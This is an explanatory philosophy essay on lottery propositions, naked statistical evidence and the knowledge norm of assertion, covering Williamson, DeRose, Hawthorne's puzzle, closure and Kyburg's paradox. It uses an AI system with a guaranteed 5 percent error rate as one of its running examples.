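# Lottery propositions, naked statistical evidence and assertions backed by error-rate guarantees

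## Three cases of high probability and the rule that one should assert only what one knows

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, has a long-standing problem about lotteries. Someone who holds one ticket out of millions has excellent reason to think it lost, yet most people, philosophers included, deny that she knows this until she has seen the result. Legal scholars discuss much the same problem in court cases where a statistic can make it likely that a defendant caused an accident, but judges still hesitate to hold the defendant liable. More recently, the problem has arisen with some AI systems, for which statisticians can prove that no more than a chosen share of the answers will be wrong. Like the ticket holder, a person who receives one of those answers is relying on a high probability, and it is unclear whether she may pass the answer on as fact.

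### A ticket, a bus and an answer

Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and exactly one winner. The organisers have drawn the number but have not yet announced it. Anna holds one ticket, which has in fact lost, and she believes that it lost, but her only reason is the odds. On her evidence, the probability that she is right is 99.99999 percent.

The bus case comes from debates about the law of evidence. A bus hits a car late at night. The driver can prove that the bus was blue, that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the blue buses in town, and that the Red Bus Company runs the other 20 percent. She can prove nothing else about who owned the bus. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter, presents this as a tidied version of a real Massachusetts lawsuit. Most American courts would reject her claim, even though 80 percent seems to meet the ordinary civil standard, which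 requires a plaintiff to show only that her claim is more likely true than not.

In the AI case, a user asks a system what year a bridge opened, and the system answers "1932". The developers have proved that at most 5 percent of its answers to questions of this kind are wrong. Such a proof is an error-rate guarantee, a bound on how often a method errs over a population of cases, under stated assumptions. Developers get it by testing the system on questions whose answers they already have. The user has no other source on the bridge and cannot see how the system reached its answer. Suppose the answer is correct.

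Anna's probability is far higher than the driver's or the user's, yet she still doesn't seem to know. This makes it hard to explain the three cases just by saying that 80 or 95 percent is too low for knowledge. Adding tickets, even a billion of them, would make her belief a safer bet, but it would be just as tempting to say that she doesn't know, because she hasn't seen the result.

*Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2018) collects statements to this effect from several epistemologists and checks them against the opinions of ordinary people in an online survey. Participants read about Harry, who holds a losing ticket, has missed the announcement and believes from the odds alone that he lost. When Harry's chance of winning was 1 in 10,000, 14 percent said that he knew he had lost. In a separate group, which read that his chance was 1 in 10^80, 17 percent said so. With roughly eighty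 people in each group, that difference is too small to distinguish from random variation.

When the same people were asked whether Harry was *justified* in believing that he had lost, their answers did change with the odds, and the share saying yes rose from 82 to 97 percent. So respondents noticed the change in probability and counted it towards justification, but not towards knowledge. A survey like this measures how people use the word "know", which is different from what knowledge is, and about one respondent in six did say that Harry knew. Still, the data fit well with the philosophers' claim that the size of the lottery makes no difference.

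The probability can be raised in the bus and AI cases too, by giving the Blue Bus Company 99.9 percent of the blue buses or tightening the developers' bound on errors from 5 percent to 0.1 percent. The driver still has only a fact about the fleet, and the user only a fact about the system's answers taken together. Intuitions are less firm here than with the lottery. Ebert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which mock jurors would not hold a company liable on bare statistics at 80 percent, while a majority would at 99.9 percent. But jurors may accept a risk of error and find a company liable without thinking they know that it is. The AI system also differs from a lottery in that it processes the particular question before answering, though it is not obvious whether this helps a user who cannot see what the system did.

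### A newspaper that is sometimes wrong

So a tiny chance of error doesn't seem to be enough for knowledge, and knowledge doesn't seem to require a chance of error as tiny as Anna's.

Suppose a morning newspaper misprints one result in ten thousand, and it is Ben's only source for the news that the Chicago Bulls beat the New York Knicks. His chance of being wrong is a thousand times Anna's. Yet if someone asks him whether the Bulls won, "Yes, they did" is a good reply, and he seems to know it. The example, except for the exact misprint rate, comes from *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries* (DeRose, 1996), which points out that Ben has no need to add "probably". DeRose grants that a determined sceptic could talk Ben into adding it, but people feel the doubt about Anna without a sceptic's help.

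The contrast remains when both people hold lottery tickets. If Anna herself read the winning number in the newspaper, her chance of error would fall below one in ten million, because she would have both the odds and the report. The comparison therefore needs a different reader. Carla holds one of a hundred tickets in a village raffle and reads in the newspaper that another number won. She could have won only if her ticket came up (1 chance in 100) and the paper misprinted the result (1 in 10,000). Her chance of error is about one in a million, ten times Anna's, yet Carla seems to know that she lost and Anna doesn't.

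Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, use a similar pair of tickets but set the final probabilities equal, at one in a million each. They reach the same verdict and add that it is hard to deny knowledge to the newspaper reader without accepting a fairly global scepticism. That seems right, because most of what anyone learns from newspapers, from witnesses or by looking carries at least that much risk.

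DeRose has counterexamples to some quick explanations of the contrast. One explanation is that Anna can't know the outcome because there isn't one yet. But the organisers have already drawn the number, so the outcome is as settled as that of last night's basketball game. Another, which DeRose calls a favourite of the person on the street, is that somebody has to win, and the winner's ticket is just like Anna's. DeRose responds by imagining a billionaire who hands numbered tickets to a million people and then draws one number out of a hundred million. The odds are 99 to 1 that nobody wins. A ticket holder in this lottery has no reason to think that there is a winning ticket, but she still doesn't seem to know that hers lost.

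DeRose also runs the test in the other direction. A newspaper adopts a new printing procedure that makes its scores more reliable overall, but in each edition of over a million copies, one copy reports every winner as a loser and every loser as a winner. Readers know this but can't tell who has the bad copy. DeRose expects that nearly all of them would still answer "Yes, they did" when asked about the game. This is his expectation, not a poll result, and a reader who dwells on the bad copy may start to waver. If he is right, though, the known bad copy doesn't take away Ben's apparent knowledge, just as the absence of a winning ticket doesn't give the billionaire's guests knowledge.

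The same contrast arises in cases without newspapers. Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* describes a computer that picks its background colour at random when it starts, with a one-in-a-million chance of red and blue otherwise. The owner switches it on and leaves the room without looking. Bruce, who has never heard of the random setting, walks in and sees a blue screen. He might be hallucinating, or a coloured light might be shining on the screen, and Smith assumes that the chance of something like this is well above one in a million. So Bruce runs a greater risk of error than the owner does. Yet Bruce can say "it's blue" and seems to know it, while the owner ought to say that it is overwhelmingly likely to be blue and that he hasn't checked.

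### Naked and individualised evidence

Anna believes what philosophers call a *lottery proposition*, a highly probable claim supported only by the odds, such as "this ticket lost". Such a claim need not involve an actual lottery. "The screen is blue" is also a lottery proposition for the owner, who has only the odds to support it.

Anna and Ben appear to differ in the kind of evidence they have. Anna has *naked statistical evidence* (also called "bare" or "merely" statistical), which covers how often something is true in a group but not how this case came about. The driver's figure for the blue buses is an example, and at first sight the 5 percent bound is too. Ben has *individualised evidence*, which people take to bear on the particular case. The standard legal example is an eyewitness report.

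The word "naked" can mislead, since the driver has her own testimony that a blue bus hit her as well as the market share. According to *When Statistical Evidence Is not Specific Enough*, there is always other evidence, but without the statistic the party relying on it would have no chance of winning. The paper concedes that this description is vague and that the literature has no clear definition.

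The distinction also can't be between evidence that comes with an error rate and evidence that doesn't. Enoch and colleagues compare an eyewitness who is about 70 percent reliable with a company that owns about 70 percent of the buses. Out of a hundred buses that the witness identifies as the company's in similar conditions, about thirty will belong to someone else. Her report, like the market share, therefore places the bus in a group of which about 70 percent are the company's. Yet courts accept the witness's report and are reluctant to rely on the market share. Enoch and colleagues warn that saying her report is about *this* bus only renames the problem. The market share also indicates something about this bus, so we still need to explain in what further way the witness's report is about it, and why that should matter.

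### Possible worlds

Many of the proposed explanations use possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. The actual world is one of these. In another, everything is the same up to the moment of the draw, and then Anna's number comes out. Philosophers rank possible worlds by *closeness*, which is roughly how little they differ from the actual world, and use the ranking to judge "what if" claims. For example, "if the Bulls had lost, the paper would have said so" is true if the paper reports a loss in the closest worlds in which the Bulls lose.

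As Enoch and colleagues note, a less likely world is not always a more distant one. The world in which Anna wins is very improbable, but it is close on most ways of ranking worlds, because only a few balls would have to fall differently. Closeness thus gives philosophers a second scale on which to compare Anna with Ben, and they hope it will correct the order that probability gets wrong.

### The knowledge norm of assertion

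Whether Anna knows may affect what she is entitled to say. To *flatly assert* something is to state it without a hedge, as in "my ticket lost" rather than "my ticket almost certainly lost". The *knowledge norm of assertion* is the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. Its best-known defence begins with *Knowing and asserting* (Williamson 1996), which explores the hypothesis that assertion, like a game, has constitutive rules. On this view, someone must at least implicitly grasp the knowledge rule to have mastered assertion, just as someone must grasp how a bishop moves to be playing chess.

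The norm sets a condition for permissible assertion, and a speaker who breaks it need not be blameworthy. If Ben reads a misprint and tells a friend that the Bulls won when they lost, he breaks the norm, but many of its defenders would say that he has a good excuse, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains. The same article surveys rival norms that require less than knowledge, such as truth or reasonable belief. Lotteries are part of the evidence for the knowledge norm, because "your ticket lost" sounds wrong from someone who knows only the odds.

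If the norm holds and Anna doesn't know that her ticket lost, she may not flatly assert that it did, however probable it is. She may still make hedged statements, since she knows the odds. Likewise, the AI user may say that at least 95 percent of the system's answers to such questions are right, provided she knows that the guarantee's assumptions hold. What she may say about the bridge is harder to settle.

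Philosophers dispute whether AI systems assert or know anything at all. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that even fine-tuned language models cannot assert because the people they interact with cannot sanction them, while *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds weighty considerations on both sides. Whatever the outcome of that dispute, we can ask whether a speaker's grounds, or the grounds she passes on to a hearer, could amount to knowledge. The two can differ for the same answer. A developer who publishes "1932" may have looked at the record of the bridge's opening, while a reader who receives only the year and the 5 percent figure has grounds that look much more like Anna's than Ben's.

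## Why "your ticket has lost" seems wrong to say

Suppose Anna's friend Leo, who hasn't heard the result either, tells her, "Your ticket didn't win." He is right, and the odds were almost ten million to one in his favour. But when Anna finds out that he was relying only on the odds, she can fairly complain that he spoke as if he had heard the result. Williamson uses a case like this in *Knowing and asserting* and in chapter 11 of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) to argue for the knowledge norm of assertion.

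### Williamson's argument

Leo's statement is true and still seems improper, so truth alone doesn't entitle a speaker to assert something. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, quotes Williamson as saying that the speaker's fault is to represent himself as having "a kind of authority" that he lacks.

High probability doesn't give him that authority either. Suppose people could assert anything more probable than some threshold, say 99.999 percent. Leo's claim already meets it. For any higher threshold below 100 percent, the same claim about a large enough lottery would meet that one too, and "Your ticket didn't win" would sound no better. Leo could properly say that the ticket almost certainly lost, because that is a claim about the odds, which he knows.

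According to Williamson, Leo's assertion seems wrong because Leo doesn't know that the ticket lost. If one must assert only what one knows, Leo has broken the rule, however large the lottery. Williamson also holds that asserting anything on merely probabilistic grounds is faulty in the same way, whether or not it concerns a lottery.

This argument can look circular. Williamson uses Leo's ignorance to support the norm, while John Hawthorne, who develops the same ideas in *Knowledge and Lotteries*, uses the norm to argue that people like Leo are ignorant. Hill and Schechter, in *Hawthorne's Lottery Puzzle and the Nature of Belief*, reject both conclusions but defend the argument against the charge of circularity. They read it as offering one explanation with two parts, that speakers must know what they assert and that they realise they don't know lottery propositions. The reluctance to say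 "your ticket lost" would support both parts together, provided that no other explanation is better.

DeRose's explanation assumes less. His working hypothesis is that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, and that ticket holders don't *seem* to know that they lost. That would make Leo's statement sound wrong even if philosophical argument eventually showed that he did know.

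### Challenges, hedges and Moore's paradox

Ordinary conversation, as well as lotteries, provides evidence for the norm. If someone says that a meeting has moved to Tuesday, it is nearly always appropriate to ask, "How do you know?" Although she said nothing about knowing, she can't dismiss the question on that ground. If she has no answer, she will probably retreat to "Well, I think it has", and her listeners will take her to have withdrawn the original claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Peter Unger with pointing this out in 1975. In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri recalls that the question once stopped him mid-conversation.

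Williamson adds two blunter challenges, "Do you know that?" and "You don't know that!" The second is a decisive reply to Leo's flat statement, but it would miss the point if he had said that the ticket almost certainly lost. Questions follow a similar pattern. "Did the Bulls win?" and "Do you know whether the Bulls won?" call for the same answer, and someone who can't answer the first normally says "I don't know", even though the question was about the game rather than their knowledge.

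G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, though it could easily be true of someone. The lottery version is "My ticket lost, but I don't know that it lost." If Anna's ticket lost and she doesn't know that it did, this sentence is true of her, but she still can't properly say it.

The knowledge norm has a neat explanation. Let $p$ be the claim that the ticket lost and $Kp$ the claim that Anna knows it. To assert the whole sentence properly, she would have to know the whole sentence:

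$$K(p \land \neg Kp)$$

If a ticket holder knew the conjunction $p \wedge \neg Kp$, where $p$ is the proposition that her ticket lost and $Kp$ means that she knows it, she would know each half, $p$ and $\neg Kp$. But only truths can be known, so $\neg Kp$ would be true, and she would both know and not know that her ticket lost. Since nobody can know such a conjunction about herself, the knowledge norm forbids everyone to assert it.

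The hedged statements show that Anna's problem isn't a lack of confidence. DeRose finds nothing wrong with saying that the ticket is probably a loser, or even that it is "quite certain" that it has lost. Only the plain "It's a loser" sounds wrong, although it is no more emphatic than the "quite certain" version.

The Moore sentences are weaker evidence that assertion requires *knowledge* in particular, because "It lost, but I'm not certain that it lost" strikes many people as just as bad. Jason Stanley has proposed on this basis that people should assert only what they are certain of. That requirement looks too strong for Ben and his newspaper. He would sound odd saying "The Bulls won, but I'm not certain that they won", yet someone who knows that newspapers make mistakes can still properly say "The Bulls won". The contrast between Anna and Ben therefore seems a better guide to what assertion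 requires than the Moore sentences.

### Two ways the statement might mislead

The main rival explanations come from Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Grice held that listeners expect speakers to cooperate, which includes saying what is true, having adequate evidence for it, being as informative as the conversation requires and staying relevant. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners look for an assumption that would make it cooperative. A *conversational implicature* is what a speaker conveys in this way, beyond the literal meaning of the words.

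Weiner (2005) argues in *Must we know what we say?* that the rule for assertion requires only truth, and that general rules of conversation explain why some true assertions still seem wrong. Leo's statement is true, so he hasn't broken the rule for assertion. But Anna already knows that her ticket almost certainly lost, so if Leo has only the odds, he has told her nothing new. She will naturally assume he spoke because he has seen the result, and since he hasn't, he has misled her.

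This explanation has several strengths. It doesn't mention knowledge, and it can explain why adding tickets to the lottery doesn't help, since longer odds only make it more obvious to Anna that she has probably lost. It also allows for exceptions. In one of Weiner's examples, pranksters show a woman a fake broadcast in which her number comes up. A friend who knows about the prank tells her, "Your ticket didn't win; that's a videotape of a fake broadcast." The remark clearly has a point, and many people would not object to it.

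I doubt that the example settles much, and a critic can say why without appealing to the norm.

The friend knows the broadcast is fake, but he hasn't seen the real draw, in which her ticket might have won. Strictly, he can tell her only that the tape gives her no reason to think she won.

Hill and Schechter also draw on Grice, but they have a different suggestion in mind, and they begin by questioning the data. In their example, a man working out whether he can afford a sailboat says he had better factor in the chance of winning the lottery, since he has a ticket. His friend replies, "Get serious. We both know that you're not going to win the lottery." People say this sort of thing all the time, and it sounds perfectly reasonable.

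Suppose a woman is deciding whether to keep her ticket or sell it for a penny. A friend should not tell her that the ticket will lose. With ten million tickets and a prize of five million dollars, the ticket is worth 50 cents on average, fifty times what the buyer is offering. She needs to hear about the small chance of winning, because treating it as zero would lead her to sell. The man with the sailboat would make the same decision even if he treated his chance as zero. Hill and Schechter propose that a speaker who asserts something suggests that it is more relevant to the listener's needs than anything else the speaker is justified in believing. That suggestion is true in the sailboat case and false in the penny case, so only the woman's friend would mislead.

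A defender of the knowledge norm can also draw on the sailboat case. The friend says that they both *know* the ticket won't win, so the claim to knowledge sounds acceptable in the same conversation as the flat statement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, DeRose has argued elsewhere that the standards for "know" vary with the conversation and that the standards for assertion vary with them. Williamson could give a simpler reply, since he allows that people can say "Come off it, your ticket didn't win" in a joking tone, which signals that they aren't making a flat assertion. The friend's "Get serious" is quite similar, though he does seem to mean what he says.

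The penny case is harder to generalise. If the trouble comes from decisions that depend on the small chance, it should go away when no decision does. DeRose considers a lottery with no prize, held for fun, and finds that a ticket holder still can't flatly say that she lost. He also imagines that one copy of the Houston phone book has a single letter of one man's name printed in a different kind of ink. Nobody cares which copy it is, but you still don't seem to know that yours is an ordinary one.

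Hill and Schechter could reply that remarks about the ink sound odd because they are irrelevant to everybody. But "Mine is almost certainly an ordinary copy" is equally irrelevant and doesn't sound odd in the same way.

### Cancelling the suggestion

Speakers can usually cancel a conversational implicature. "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them have" without contradicting himself. This gives a test for Weiner's explanation. Suppose Leo says, "Your ticket lost. I have only the odds to go on." Anna can no longer infer that he has seen the result, so if that inference was the only problem, the statement should now be fine.

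Leo seems to take back his first sentence with his second, and Anna could reasonably ask why he didn't just say "almost certainly". Willard-Kyle tries a similar sentence, which gives the number of tickets as the reason the ticket lost, and judges it at least as bad as the plain statement.

Weiner's side can answer that the disclaimer makes the remark pointless, since Anna already knew the odds and Leo now admits that he has nothing to add. Willard-Kyle avoids this reply by making the listener a novice who has no idea what is likely to happen to her ticket. Telling her "You lost the lottery" would be informative, but it still seems improper. We can combine the novice with the disclaimer by having Leo tell her, "Your ticket lost. I haven't seen the result, but there were ten million tickets." He has told her something useful and been open about his grounds, but the first sentence is still too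 strong.

An oddity that survives an attempt to cancel it could still be conversational in origin, because disclaimers can fail. If a host says at midnight that it's getting late and adds that he isn't hinting at anything, his guests may still reach for their coats because they don't believe him. But Anna believes Leo when he says that he has only the odds, and she objects to his having only the odds.

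Perhaps the best reply for Weiner's side is to appeal instead to Grice's rule against saying things without adequate evidence. Leo's disclaimer does not excuse breaking that rule. But this reply leaves unexplained much of what the Gricean account was meant to explain. If odds of ten million to one are not adequate evidence, while a newspaper with a misprint rate of one in ten thousand is, then the difference lies in the grounds themselves, and we still need to know what it is.

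The same test applies to Hill and Schechter's version. Suppose the friend tells the woman with the penny offer, "Your ticket will lose, though there is a one in ten million chance that it will win." He has given her the information she needed, but he sounds as if he is correcting himself. Hill and Schechter could attribute this to the word "chance", which they think has two meanings. In one, saying that there is a chance, for a particular person, that the ticket will win means that nothing she knows rules it out. In the other, "chance" only reports a numerical probability, which they think is compatible with knowing that the ticket will lose. Replacing "chance" with "probability" makes the sentence a little less jarring, but it still isn't a natural thing to say.

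Ben can pass the test that Leo fails, because "The Bulls won. I have only the newspaper to go on" sounds fine. DeRose goes further and describes a conversation in which a speaker is reminded that newspapers make mistakes and agrees that his grounds are therefore probabilistic. When he is then asked whether the Bulls won, he can still answer "Yes, they won."

This comparison is awkward for the Gricean explanations, because Ben's assertion still seems acceptable when he is open about the risk of error. It is also awkward for Williamson's claim that merely probabilistic grounds are the problem, because Ben has just admitted that his grounds are probabilistic, at least in the sense that they could mislead him at a known rate. McKinnon (2013), in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Irrelevant Alternatives*, criticises Williamson's analysis and looks for a theory that rules out "My ticket lost" but allows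 "My car is in the driveway", which is also open to error.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion is Weak* that assertion demands much less than any of this implies, and that one can properly assert something without knowing it or being sure of it. In one of their examples, 1,500 people hold one lottery ticket each and Claire holds the other 500. If someone asks who you think will win, you can reasonably name Claire, although her chance is only 25 percent. That seems right about what people think, but a question with "do you think" in it invites a weaker answer than a plain question does. If somebody asked after the draw who won, "Claire did" would be a bad answer from someone who knew only how many tickets each person held.

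### Keeping the data without the norm

Hill and Schechter suggest, as a rough alternative to the knowledge norm, that one should assert only what one justifiably believes. Their reason is that people don't normally criticise a speaker who had good reasons but turned out to be wrong. Williamson would say that such a speaker broke the knowledge norm but has an excuse. Hill and Schechter reply that a strict rule with a system of excuses is more complicated than a milder rule, so we should prefer the milder one unless the evidence is against it.

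Hill and Schechter's rule has to explain what is wrong with saying "It lost, but I don't know that it lost." They assume the standard theory, on which a person can fail to know something in four ways. It might be false, she might not believe it, she might not be justified in believing it, or she might be right only by accident, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped clock. If she had good reason to think that any of these applied to her, that would undermine either her belief or her justification for it, so she could hardly be justified in asserting both halves of the sentence at once.

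That works well for most examples, but Anna may be an exception. In the survey by Ebert and colleagues, most people said that Harry was justified in believing that he had lost, but few said that he knew. If those respondents are right, somebody in his position could be justified in believing both that his ticket lost and that he doesn't know it. The justified-belief rule would then let him say "My ticket lost, but I don't know that it did", which sounds terrible. Hill and Schechter can avoid this result because they are inclined to think that people do know lottery propositions, but anyone who denies that needs a different rule.

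Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, also denies that knowledge is the norm of assertion, but he requires more than ordinary justification. The speaker needs justification of "the kind that puts one in a position to know" (quoted in Willard-Kyle). The odds don't give Anna this kind of justification, so she may not say that her ticket lost, but Ben's newspaper does give it to him. If the paper has misprinted the score, Ben says something false, but nothing was wrong with his justification, so on Kvanvig's view he has asserted properly. Kvanvig can therefore accept that Anna's assertion would be wrong without having to treat Ben's as wrong but excusable.

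Willard-Kyle objects that knowledge has an "uncomfortable pride of place" in this view. If assertion doesn't aim at knowledge, he sees no clear reason to require justification good enough for knowledge rather than justification that makes the claim probable. Kvanvig could reply that a rule may require people to take the right means to an end without requiring them to succeed. For example, we expect a doctor to choose a treatment of the kind that cures, but her choice isn't improper just because the patient fails to recover. This reply, however, accepts that assertion aims at knowledge.

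Willard-Kyle's own proposal departs from the knowledge norm for another reason. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, a paediatrician understands the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism, but stops believing it in his grief after his daughter's diagnosis. When a patient's parents ask, he tells them that there is no connection. This seems proper to say, even though he doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it. Willard-Kyle concludes that a speaker needs only to be in a position to know, which is roughly knowledge without the belief. This allows the doctor's assertion but not Leo's, because nobody with Leo's evidence could know that the ticket lost.

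So even if the case of Ben's misprint or the doctor's case shows that the knowledge norm is false, Leo's statement would still be improper. But the inference from "Leo may not say it" to "Leo doesn't know it" would change. Kvanvig's and Willard-Kyle's rules both keep a version of that inference, since both require grounds good enough for knowledge. If assertion requires only justified belief, the inference fails, and the claim that Anna doesn't know has to rest on direct judgments about her case.

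The contrast with Ben doesn't depend on any of these rules. Leo can't make his statement acceptable by adding tickets to the lottery or by admitting that he has only the odds. Ben doesn't need to hedge or apologize, even though his risk of error is a thousand times greater. If Weiner or Hill and Schechter are right after all, the contrast has less to do with knowledge, but Leo should still hedge whenever his listener would otherwise think he had seen the result, or would make a worse decision without the odds.

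## How far the lottery problem spreads into ordinary knowledge

It seems to cost very little to say that Anna doesn't know her ticket lost, since she will hear the result soon enough. John Hawthorne's *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004) shows that it may cost a great deal. Suppose Anna has a modest salary and no savings, and a friend asks whether she is coming on safari this year. She says that she can't afford it, and she seems to know this as well as people know most things about their own finances. But the lottery prize would pay for dozens of safaris, so if she can't afford even one, her ticket must have lost. Hawthorne's puzzle, applied to Anna, runs as follows:

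1. Anna knows that she won't be able to afford a safari this year.
2. Given the size of the prize, this entails that her ticket lost, and Anna competently deduces that it did.
3. Whoever knows p, and competently deduces q from p, knows q.
4. So Anna knows that her ticket lost.
5. But Anna doesn't know that her ticket lost.

The first three claims imply the fourth, which contradicts the fifth. Claim 3 is the principle of *closure*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* requires that the person come to believe q by deducing it, because someone who never draws the inference, or who believes q for a bad reason, is not a counterexample. Hawthorne adds that the person must still know p when she finishes the deduction. This condition is compatible with the view that Anna knows about the safari until she starts thinking about her ticket.

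The deduction adds no risk, because if p entails q, q is at least as probable as p. It is more likely that Anna's ticket lost than that she can't afford the safari, since she could lose the lottery and still come into money some other way, such as an inheritance. Yet it seems harder to know that her ticket lost.

### Cars, hearts and newspapers

People who never play the lottery face the same puzzle. Hawthorne's version comes from an example in Vogel's *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?* (1990). You parked your car on Avenue A a few hours ago and remember exactly where, so you seem to know where it is. If it is on Avenue A, no thief has driven it away. But thieves take hundreds of cars every day in large American cities, and many people feel that you don't know yours hasn't been stolen.

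Vogel finds three similarities between the car and a lottery ticket. A theft, like a win, would be improbable but not abnormal. The theft figures give you some small reason to think that your car is gone, just as the odds give Anna some small reason to think that she won. And your car is like all the others parked in such streets, so it would be arbitrary to believe that yours wasn't stolen without believing the same of every other car, and you know that some of them were.

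Many other beliefs fit this description. A review of Hawthorne's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that we enter a lottery merely by being alive, and its "winners" die of a heart attack tomorrow. Anyone who knows she will be at work tomorrow would have to know that she won't be among them. Hawthorne thinks quantum mechanics may extend the problem even to your belief that the chair in front of you will still be a chair in a moment.

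The same construction works for any source with a known error rate, such as a newspaper, an eyewitness, a thermometer or one's own memory. Suppose Ben reads in his newspaper that the Bulls won. If he knows that they won and that the paper reports a win, he can deduce that this report is not one of the paper's misprints. Rereading the report won't help him check this, because a misprint would look the same. His only reason to believe it seems to be the misprint rate, one in ten thousand, which makes "this is not one of the misprints" look like a lottery proposition.

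Fred Dretske raised a similar worry when he argued that the stripes of a zebra at the zoo are no evidence that it isn't a cleverly disguised mule, since a disguised mule would have stripes too. Vogel replies that the stripes alone wouldn't let you know that it is a zebra either. If you saw a striped animal in a field while driving through ranch country, it would be far from clear that you knew what it was. At the zoo you also know what zoos are like, and this background knowledge supports both the claim that the animal is a zebra and the claim that it isn't a disguised mule.

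Ben has background knowledge too. He knows that reporters attend the games and that editors check the scores. But he knows that the checks sometimes fail, and he has no separate evidence that they worked this time. It doesn't help much to say that he learns there was no misprint by deducing it from the score, because he could do that every morning and conclude at the end of the season that the paper had made no mistakes, without ever having checked a score against another source.

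The user has only the 5 percent bound as evidence that the AI system's answer about the bridge isn't one of the wrong ones. It is hard to conclude from that alone that she can't know the bridge opened in 1932, because Ben relies on the same sort of claim about his newspaper. Anyone who thinks that he knows and she doesn't has to find some other difference between them, and Anna's case suggests that it won't be the size of the risk.

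### Kyburg's paradox

Henry Kyburg's paradox, from 1961, concerns what it is rational to accept. Suppose a person accepts any claim with a probability of at least 0.99, and consider a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Let $L_i$ be the claim that ticket $i$ loses. Then

$$P(L_i) = \frac{999}{1000} = 0.999$$

for every ticket, so he accepts that ticket 1 loses, that ticket 2 loses, and so on up to ticket 1,000. If he may also accept the conjunction of any claims that he accepts, he can conclude that all the tickets lose. But he also accepts that one of them wins, which has probability 1, so he has accepted a contradiction.

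The probability of the conjunction shows where the trouble starts. For the first $k$ tickets,

$$P(L_1 \land \dots \land L_k) = 1 - \frac{k}{1000}.$$

With ten tickets this is exactly 0.99. With eleven it is 0.989, so under the threshold rule he can still accept each of the eleven claims but can no longer accept their conjunction. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't help, because a lottery with 10,000 tickets produces the same contradiction.

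Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* traces the paradox to three principles: it is rational to believe whatever is probable enough, it is rational to believe the conjunction of things it is rational to believe, and it is never rational to believe a contradiction. Kyburg gave up the second. He thought that all reasonable people accept some claims with "nothing but their probability to recommend them", such as that the sun will rise tomorrow. Most later philosophers were unwilling to give up the conjunction principle and looked instead for something to replace the probability threshold in the first, such as normic support.

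Dana Nelkin, in a chapter of Douven's book, argues that a high statistical probability alone never makes a belief rational. She believes that she will be in Munich next month, although her flight is more likely to be cancelled than a ticket in a million-ticket lottery is to win. She thinks this belief differs from a belief about a lottery ticket because she can also rely on her intentions, her plans and the receipt for her plane ticket. This fits the judgments about Anna and Ben well, but if Ben has only the misprint rate to rule out a misprint, Nelkin would need to explain why his newspaper gives him more than statistical support.

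The conjunction problem also arises for ordinary knowledge. Suppose Ben reads ten thousand scores over the years and, by good luck, they are all correct. If he knows each of them, and people know whatever they competently deduce from several things they know, then he can know that none of the ten thousand was wrong. If misprints are independent, the probability of this is $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 37 percent. This is a good reason to doubt closure for many premises at once, but not the single-premise version in Anna's puzzle, since her deduction doesn't add up small risks.

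### The ways out and what they cost

A sceptic can deny claim 1 and say that Anna doesn't know she can't afford the safari. By the same reasoning, you don't know where your car is, and Ben doesn't know who won. If the knowledge norm of assertion also holds, nearly everything people say is improper, as the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. Scepticism also removes the contrast that made the lottery interesting, because it puts Ben in the same position as Anna.

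Dretske denies closure instead. In *Is Knowledge Closed under Known Entailment?* (2014), a published debate, he points out that other mental states aren't closed in this way. For example, someone who regrets drinking six pints last night need not regret drinking anything at all. On this view, Anna can know that she can't afford the safari without knowing that her ticket lost. But this means she can fail to know that it lost even after correctly deducing it from things she knows. Under the knowledge norm, she may tell her friend that she can't afford the trip and that this means her ticket lost, but she may not add "so it lost".

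Vogel observes that when someone raises the possibility of theft, people often withdraw their initial claim to know where the car is, as closure would require. He admits that these intuitions are weak. Adams, Barker and Figurelli (2012), in *Towards closure on closure*, reject both his arguments and Hawthorne's in defence of theories on which knowledge must track the truth. On those theories, closure fails because of what knowledge is, so their defenders have more reason to accept the failure than someone who only wants to escape the puzzle.

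Contextualists hold that the standard for "knows" varies with the speaker's conversation. While Anna is discussing holidays, the standard is low, and she could truly say she knows that she can't afford the safari and that her ticket lost. When she starts to think about the draw, the standard rises, and she could truly say neither. Closure holds under each standard, and only seems to fail because people compare a judgment made under one with a judgment made under the other. If this view is right, speakers are surprisingly bad at noticing large changes in what their own words mean.

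Hawthorne objects that contextualism conflicts with the knowledge norm of assertion. Suppose Ben casually tells a colleague that the Bulls won, and Sue, who has a lot of money on the game, is worrying about misprints. By Sue's high standard, "Ben doesn't know that the Bulls won" is true. But whether Ben spoke properly depends on his situation rather than hers, and he did speak properly. So Sue could truly say that Ben properly asserted something he doesn't know, which contradicts the norm. DeRose has replied that Sue ought to judge Ben's assertions by Ben's standard. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this inadequate, because what Sue says can be true even if she ought not to say it. The contextualist could instead read the norm as holding each speaker to their own standard, but "one should assert only what one knows" doesn't seem to have that reading in ordinary English.

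Hawthorne is more sympathetic to the view that "knows" keeps the same meaning but whether someone knows depends partly on the *subject's* circumstances. Anna might lose her knowledge when somebody offers her a penny for the ticket, because the small chance of winning would then matter to her decision. She might also lose it just by dwelling on the draw. This view fits the knowledge norm better, but it makes knowledge depend on anxiety and stakes. In an example from Stewart Cohen, Smith reads in his itinerary that a plane stops in Chicago. Mary and John have the same evidence but much more to lose if it is wrong. If they don't know that the plane stops there, it is hard to believe that Smith does.

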